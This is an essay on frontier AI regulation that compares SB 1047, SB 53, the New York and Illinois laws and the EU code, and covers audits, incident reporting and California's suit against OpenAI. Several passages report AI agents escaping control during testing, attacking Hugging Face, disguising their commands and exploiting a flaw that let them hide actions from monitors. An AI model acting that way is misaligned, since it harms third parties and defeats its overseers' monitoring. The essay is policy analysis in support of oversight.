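At the end of that month, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January, and that smaller research projects continue. The company will also test a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later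 models more capable.

So a company that had dropped its pledge to pause still delayed, which suggests that written pledges are not the only restraint on these companies. But the delay should not be overrated. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks, at that speed it would still make about 77% more progress in a year than before.

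The events of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop when no law makes them. Those events are weaker evidence that compliance conditions work, because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and will judge for themselves when they have done enough. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

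### The alternative of a licence

Under a licensing regime, someone other than the developer decides whether development may go ahead. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The Assembly's committee stressed that SB 1047 did not create such a regime. A developer that had met the bill's preconditions could start training the same day without anyone's approval.

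*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how licensing might develop in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Release could require a second approval. Companies that refused to take part might lose the right to accumulate the most advanced chips.

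Two proposals from November 2026 fall between a licence and a compliance condition. Amodei's outline would let authorities block a model under defined conditions. It would also add a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps improve its successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold.

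| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer, subject to the courts | Its own protocol and tests | None beyond the preparation |
| Approval of training runs, as Belfield describes it | A regulator | Expected capabilities and risks, security measures, plans for testing | Until the regulator is satisfied |
| Amodei's outline | The developer, unless an authority intervenes | Risk assessments, plus tests by agencies or licensed third parties | 60 to 90 days before use in improving later models |
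| Altman and Brockman's outline | Left open | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Left open |

The main attraction of a licence is that the regulator has no revenue to lose. The regulator can also reject a poor document before training starts, while under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to go to court. This power matters if companies write one document for the law and work from another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of roughly this because it wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. A licensing office would face the same problem, but it could at least reject the application.

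The main weakness of a training licence is that the regulator would have to rely on forecasts, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Developers would have faced the same problem under SB 1047's abandoned exemption for models judged safe in advance. The available measures are crude. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

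Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt frontier runs, each once or twice a year. Companies plan these runs long in advance, so a regulator could review the plans while a company prepares, limiting the delay. Keeping the rules up to date is harder. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress may take to act, so a licensing law would have to let the agency revise its own criteria.

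The two approaches differ in practice when the evidence is unclear, because a compliance condition lets the developer proceed unless its own rules or a court stop it, while a licence makes it wait. Before pretraining, the evidence is nearly always unclear and the developer can still stop later, so waiting for approval would delay a lot of harmless work. If a state wants to require its approval for anything, it should start with publishing the weights of highly capable models, because at that point there are test results to examine and publication can't be reversed.

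## Checking that the protocol is followed

A compliance condition is weak if only the developer decides whether it has been met. The managers who want to release a model would also judge whether its tests were good enough, and outsiders would see only their conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies checking their own homework, which has often gone badly in other industries. They don't think publishing more documents would solve the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest.

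Self-checking can fail because a company is dishonest or because it doesn't know what happened. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Outside checkers therefore have to look for breaches themselves as well as ask the company about them.

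### The officer's signature

The yearly statement of compliance under SB 1047 had to assess the critical harms that the model could cause and the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it, and it had to describe how that officer had verified compliance, including the materials they read, the tests that supported the statement and any third parties they relied on.

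The description of the officer's checks is the most useful part, because the Attorney General could ask for the same materials. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so. The weakness is that a chief technology officer is often also responsible for finishing the model on time. Early versions of the bill treated a false certification as perjury, but Wiener replaced that with civil penalties in August 2024.

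California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It does not require a signed statement of compliance. Illinois has a similar prohibition from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly disclosure statement, but that covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Banning false statements is weaker than requiring a signed statement of compliance because a company can obey the ban by saying nothing.

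### What an audit can ask

An independent auditor can assess whether the developer followed its protocol, whether the protocol is adequate, or whether the model is safe. A developer can follow its protocol and still have an unsafe model.

A company can follow its protocol and still release an unsafe model. Suppose a protocol allows the release of a model that solves fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks when it has one hour for each. The model solves 12. The auditor confirms that the company followed the protocol, because staff tested the right version, the logs match the score and the responsible officer signed before the release. A month later, a criminal gives the model better tools and ten hours per task, and it breaks into a hospital's network. The protocol was inadequate because it assumed a time limit that attackers can ignore.

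Answering the three questions takes different skills. Someone used to auditing company records could answer much of the first. Judging whether a protocol is adequate takes knowledge of testing methods and of what other developers do. Judging whether a model is safe requires the auditor to run it with help from specialists in each kind of danger, and the answer will still be uncertain. Every audit report should state which question it answers, because the public will probably assume that a model is safe if its developer passed an audit.

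### Audits in SB 1047, Illinois and California's later bills

SB 1047 required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor could see unredacted materials and had to report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any violations, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had enough authority. The developer had to publish the report with redactions and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full text.

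The audit covered compliance with all of section 22603, including the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The auditor therefore formally had to consider all three questions, although most of the report's required contents concerned the first. The state did not have to issue binding rules for auditors until January 2027, a year after audits became compulsory.

SB 53 does not require an audit. Illinois was the first state to require one, in its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire independent auditors every year. The National Law Review describes these as audits of compliance with the company's own framework, so they mainly address the first question.

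Accounts differ on how much of the results officials see. According to the National Law Review, the state's emergency agency and attorney general get the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) says the officials' version is also summarised and redacted. If Hunton is right, officials will have trouble telling whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure.

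California has been working on rules for AI auditors themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes a bill under which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and anyone could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. A version of the bill in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* requires auditors to give the company the evidence behind their results and sign the report, and prohibits them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

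SB 813 would set the standards that auditors apply, but it would take effect only if AB 1405 did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June text, the bill would create a seven-member commission by July 2027. The commission would write a minimum standard for systems that comply with state law and an advanced standard for those that go well beyond it. Auditors who could show expertise in the advanced standard would become "independent verification organizations". The state could suspend or deregister auditors for conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports.

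The advanced standard would address the second and third questions, because it covers whether the company's safeguards are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate. But neither bill requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. AB 1405, as the committee analysed it in 2025, covers audits that other state laws require, and under SB 813, failing to meet a standard would not in itself create liability. It makes sense to set standards before requiring audits, but a register of auditors achieves little if nobody has to hire them. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that independent auditing be made mandatory.

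### How much an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What the auditor does | Access | State of practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time | Relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Assesses risks across the company and relies less on its statements | More non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
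| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers all the relevant systems and processes | Deeper access than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The deepest access, on a continuing basis | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information could include the model's internal workings, records of its training, the company's allocation of computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The auditor needs more of this information at each higher level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. They also want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or could sell audits, so they have an interest in the demand for such work. The levels are still useful, and Brundage and colleagues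 openly acknowledge that the higher ones are not currently achievable.

Auditors need to be able to search all the logs with their own software, because an auditor who sees only a sample of records will usually miss rare events. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to find its break-ins. Suppose that six of those runs contained a break-in and an auditor read 1,000 at random. The auditor would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

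Audits also become outdated. A company that releases a model every two months would release six between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and software would monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

Evaluators who work inside the company could notice changes sooner. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had proposed in June that the law require independent evaluation. According to the committee's analysis of SB 813, evaluators would get unredacted risk reports and access to the company's most capable models. They would publish their own view of the risk and say whether the redactions were appropriate.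 They could also publicly criticize the company's conduct but would have to protect confidential information.

This proposal is better than an audit of paperwork because it covers whether the safeguards are adequate and how high the risk is. But the September pledges are voluntary, and a company can end an arrangement that becomes uncomfortable. Evaluators who spend a year among the same colleagues may also become reluctant to embarrass them, so rotating the evaluators would help.

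### Objections to outside audits

Under both SB 1047 and the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. For example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. The US Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies.

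These measures leave the choice of auditor with the company. A stronger remedy is for the state to assign the auditors, and there is good evidence for this from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent staff repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

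The result may not carry over fully to AI, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about a model, whereas measuring a chimney's smoke again gives a definite number. Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool of qualified auditors. But the state could start with the first question, whether the company followed its protocol, because a second auditor can check the first auditor's answer against the same records.

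The shortage of auditors is a serious objection. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes the technology industry group TechNet's objection that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. That is plausible for checking records, but much less so for judging whether a model could help build a weapon. Illinois moved the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare. If California created SB 813's commission on schedule, the commission would have only six months to write standards before the first Illinois audits, and Illinois auditors would not have to follow them.

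Companies also worry about leaks, because every auditor with access is another person a thief could bribe or deceive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But a company that controls the room and the computers also has more control over what the auditor sees. That may be acceptable at the lower levels of assurance, but at AAL-4 the auditor must be able to detect deception by the company.

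### Incident reports

Incident reports are meant to let the state learn of a failure without waiting for the next audit. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned enough facts to reasonably believe that it had happened.

Under SB 53, companies have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if someone's life or safety is at imminent risk. From 2027, the California office will publish yearly reports that combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but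 it prevents customers from learning which company had the problem.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 23 July under a 72-hour rule and 4 August under California's. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before either date. The important delay was between the first warning signs in May and the discovery in July. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that delay, but one that starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred does stop the company from waiting to report until its investigation is complete.

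It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report. Under the law, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some agents did disguise their commands, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception, so California could argue that the law applied. OpenAI could reply that disguised commands on such a small scale did not show a higher catastrophic risk. A duty to report unauthorised access to other people's systems would avoid this argument.

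### Whistleblower protection

Employees may notice that their company is ignoring its protocol long before an auditor does. Under SB 1047, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for doing so. The bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks, which was important because companies often use outsiders to test their models.

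SB 53's special provisions protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster could discover that someone had switched off the monitors, yet not be covered by these provisions.

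California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so Winshell's word "illusion" goes too far. The engineer would be protected when reporting that the company had broken its published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that are not illegal, such as a risk the framework never mentions. These may be the most important dangers for the state to hear about, so the protection should cover everyone with access to relevant information, as well as the staff whose job is risk.

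SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give whoever makes a report monthly updates. Illinois requires such a channel too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the whistleblower duties in January 2027, while the National Law Review puts it a year later. Anonymity has limits in a small team, because managers may be able to guess who knew about a problem.

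### Inspection by a public body

SB 1047 let the Attorney General request unredacted documents but did not create a staff of inspectors, so someone in the office would have had to know which document to ask for. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which should help the office know what to request.

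New York has done the most to build public expertise. Its DIGIT office will oversee large developers, which must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has also launched the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Unlike a hired auditor, it doesn't depend on the company for its next contract. It will be able to find out more if it gets access to unreleased models and internal records, rather than only the products that any customer can use.

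*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's panel goes further, recommending that state officials be allowed to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Officials would find that power hard to use well without inspectors, because they would have to decide quickly and might have little information besides the company's own account.

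### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Reuters, it was the first suit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that one of the suit's two claims uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought under SB 53 itself.

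California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also describes an intrusion into Australian government websites in June.

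According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has repeated the figure of 80 incidents in public, but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI maintains it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

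The state wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

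The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because the court can compare what OpenAI told the public with the company's own records. For the nuisance claim, the court must weigh the danger of attacks to many people, most of whom were not attacked. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence against a charge of misleading the public, but it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

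Much of the dispute is about access to information. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. If SB 1047 had been law and had covered these models, the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted protocol and the latest audit report without first opening an investigation.

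No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over relevant evidence before trial. If the parties settle first, much of that evidence may never become public.

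## What enacted laws and the EU code require instead

Suppose a company has published a rule against releasing any model that solves more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 30. A law that requires companies to publish and follow their own rules forbids this release, but only because the company published that rule. Under the same law, a competitor that published only a promise to take hacking seriously could release an equally capable model. A law against releases that pose an unreasonable risk applies to both companies, whatever they have promised.

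SB 1047 would have enforced a company's promises and set a level of risk at which it must stop. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois enforce those promises but don't set such a level. The first version of New York's law did set one, and the EU's voluntary code asks companies to hold back a model if they find its risks unacceptable.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten topics, such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and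 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that never uses outside testers could apparently comply by disclosing that.

The words "comply with" matter most because the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes a compliance condition into its framework has to obey it, but no clause requires it to write one, and none forbids training or releasing a model. The drawback is that precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. In the example above, only the company with the 20-task rule risks a penalty.

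The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A product that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, so releasing it one day early, without a promised test, would more than cover a single maximum penalty. SB 53 doesn't provide for injunctions against developers that break their frameworks, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The Attorney General could seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law, which he is already using against OpenAI, but a judge would first have to accept that breaking a framework is an unlawful business practice.

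SB 1047 would have required a protocol before training. SB 53 requires a safety framework only once a company has begun training a model above 10^26 operations, and only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no revenue doesn't need a framework, even if it spends $2 billion on training. Its main duties are to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date and intended uses. The legislature expected to adjust these definitions, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year from 2027.

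Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, and they need a new report for each substantially modified version. They can publish the report on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand. The framework's ten topics don't include what outsiders might do with published weights, although a thorough risk assessment would cover that.

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in one respect. A company that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, whereas SB 1047 required only records and dates.

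### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025, which AGORA reproduces, required a "safety and security protocol" and appropriate safeguards before deployment. Section 1421(2) also banned deploying a model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce these rules.

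The amending bill, S.8828, repealed and replaced that article. In the text on the New York State Senate's website, the new section 1421 covers frameworks, yearly reviews, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. It does not forbid deployment at any level of risk, and the new article does not contain the phrase "unreasonable risk".

Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. AGORA gives 19 December 2025 as the date of enactment, and the original act was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The ban therefore appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the whole act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the new effective date as 1 January 2027.

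Readers could easily have missed the change. Morrison Foerster list three effects of the amendment, namely a narrower class of large developers, lower penalties and a later start, and describe the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is fair as far as transparency goes, but their alert does not mention the ban. The two texts differ in several other ways:

| Subject | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
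|---|---|---|
| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Safeguards before deployment | Required | The company describes how it applies safeguards |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Release and most internal use | Making the model available to outsiders, except mainly to develop or evaluate it |
| Test records that let others repeat the tests | Required | Not required |
| State access to the protocol or framework | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No such right, but the state office may consider requiring companies to send their frameworks |
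| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General | Not mentioned |
| Distilled models costing over $5 million | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Following one's own document | Implied by the duty to "implement" it | An express duty, with a penalty |
| Reasons for changing the document | Not required | Required within 30 days |

The amendment removed the distillation clause, so the National Law Review's account, which still lists it, is misleading. The amendment also removed developers' duty to keep the full protocol for as long as they deploy the model plus five years. They now have to keep only the passages they redact, for five years.

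New York also gained a little. The express duty to comply makes it harder for a company to treat its framework as merely aspirational. New York also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' frameworks identical, and companies will probably write one document for both, but a vague document is easier to challenge in New York.

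The amended act contains one rule that forbids developers from going ahead with a model. Under section 1428, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the new office's costs. Unlike the old ban, this rule covers development. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so section 1428 does not stop a company that has filed and paid from operating a model, however dangerous it is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid share.

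### Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine call it the third state law built on the same core template. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and yearly audits, but no ban on training or releasing a model. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

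The audits, which start in 2028, improve on the other two states' laws because someone outside the company will check whether it kept its promises, but they don't change what the company has to promise. Developers must renew their disclosure statement every year in Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and every two years in New York.

Legislators seem to agree easily on this kind of law. LegiScan records votes of 110–0 in the Illinois House and 52–5 in the Senate, whereas the California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15.

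### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the code of practice by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues gives them a detailed way to do so. A company that signs the code's Safety and Security chapter must finish writing a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting it on the market.

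Measure 4.2 of the chapter is the closest provision in any current instrument to SB 1047's compliance condition. Signatories agree not to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, and may also have to restrict or withdraw it. Unlike New York's original ban, the measure applies to development.

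Under the EU code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make European law more binding than a voluntary code would suggest. They apply only to models on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a research model that a company never releases.

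| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier AI framework | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework | Safety and Security Framework |
| Who must write it | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | As in California | As in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
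| When it must exist | Once such a company has begun training | Before deployment | As in California, from January 2027 | As in California, from January 2027 | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before market release, whichever comes first |
| Covers training | Partly, through the security of unreleased weights | Barely; its duties start at deployment | As in California | Partly, through cybersecurity | Yes |
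| Covers modified models | The developer's own substantial changes | Tests must consider changes by others | The developer's own substantial changes | The developer's own substantial changes | Yes, across the model's life cycle |
| Forbids going ahead | No | Deployment at unreasonable risk | Only without a disclosure statement | No ban in the official summary | Under the code, while the company finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also seek withdrawal |
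| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The case for disclosure first

The argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Companies have most of the expertise and nearly all the data. AI changes so fast that a safeguard written into law today may be useless in two years, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. If companies have to publish their practices, lawmakers can learn which ones work before making any compulsory.

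California's expert working group laid the foundation for this approach in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modelling and simulations. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the group took comments from more than 60 experts, and one of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The report warned that the cost of inaction could be "extremely high", and cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists.

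In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer, Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also write that California should not stop at SB 53 and will need to respond to AI that automates its own development.

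The Carnegie report makes a careful case, but it is not independent support for the working group's ideas, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group and co-wrote the report. He now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has since joined OpenAI. The report discloses all this.

A bigger problem is that disclosure can inform later laws only if companies disclose the right things. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents, and OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. A law designed to gather evidence might not have required a report on the most informative event of its first year. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would easily fix this.

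It is harder to say when the evidence will be sufficient. SB 53 specifies no date or finding that would trigger a move from disclosure to binding rules. The Department of Technology's yearly review concerns only which models and companies the law covers. Without such a trigger, opponents of any new rule can keep asking for another year of study. A California State Assembly analysis written before SB 53 was enacted quotes Bengio and colleagues' warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible".

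### The case for binding conditions

CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. The incidents of 2026 changed the politics of regulation, and that September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger measures, including an emergency shutdown mechanism similar to part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Disclosure can help customers and investors avoid careless companies, but it does little to protect third parties. Hugging Face could have read every published framework and still been attacked, because the danger came from tests inside another company.

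It is less obvious which binding condition would have helped. Safety advocates have most reason to regret the removal of New York's original ban, but it would not have applied to the incident that best supports their case. The ban's definition of "deploy" excluded evaluating a frontier model, which is what OpenAI was doing. SB 1047's ban had the same exception.

The incidents are therefore weak evidence for banning risky releases but much stronger evidence for setting conditions on how companies run their tests. A law could require a company to keep its monitors on whenever agents with hacking skills have access to tools, and to have someone on call with the authority to stop a run. An inspector could simulate an escape and time the response. Such rules don't depend on knowing exactly how capable a model is, and other companies would have trouble arguing that they are impractical because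 OpenAI has already adopted similar ones.

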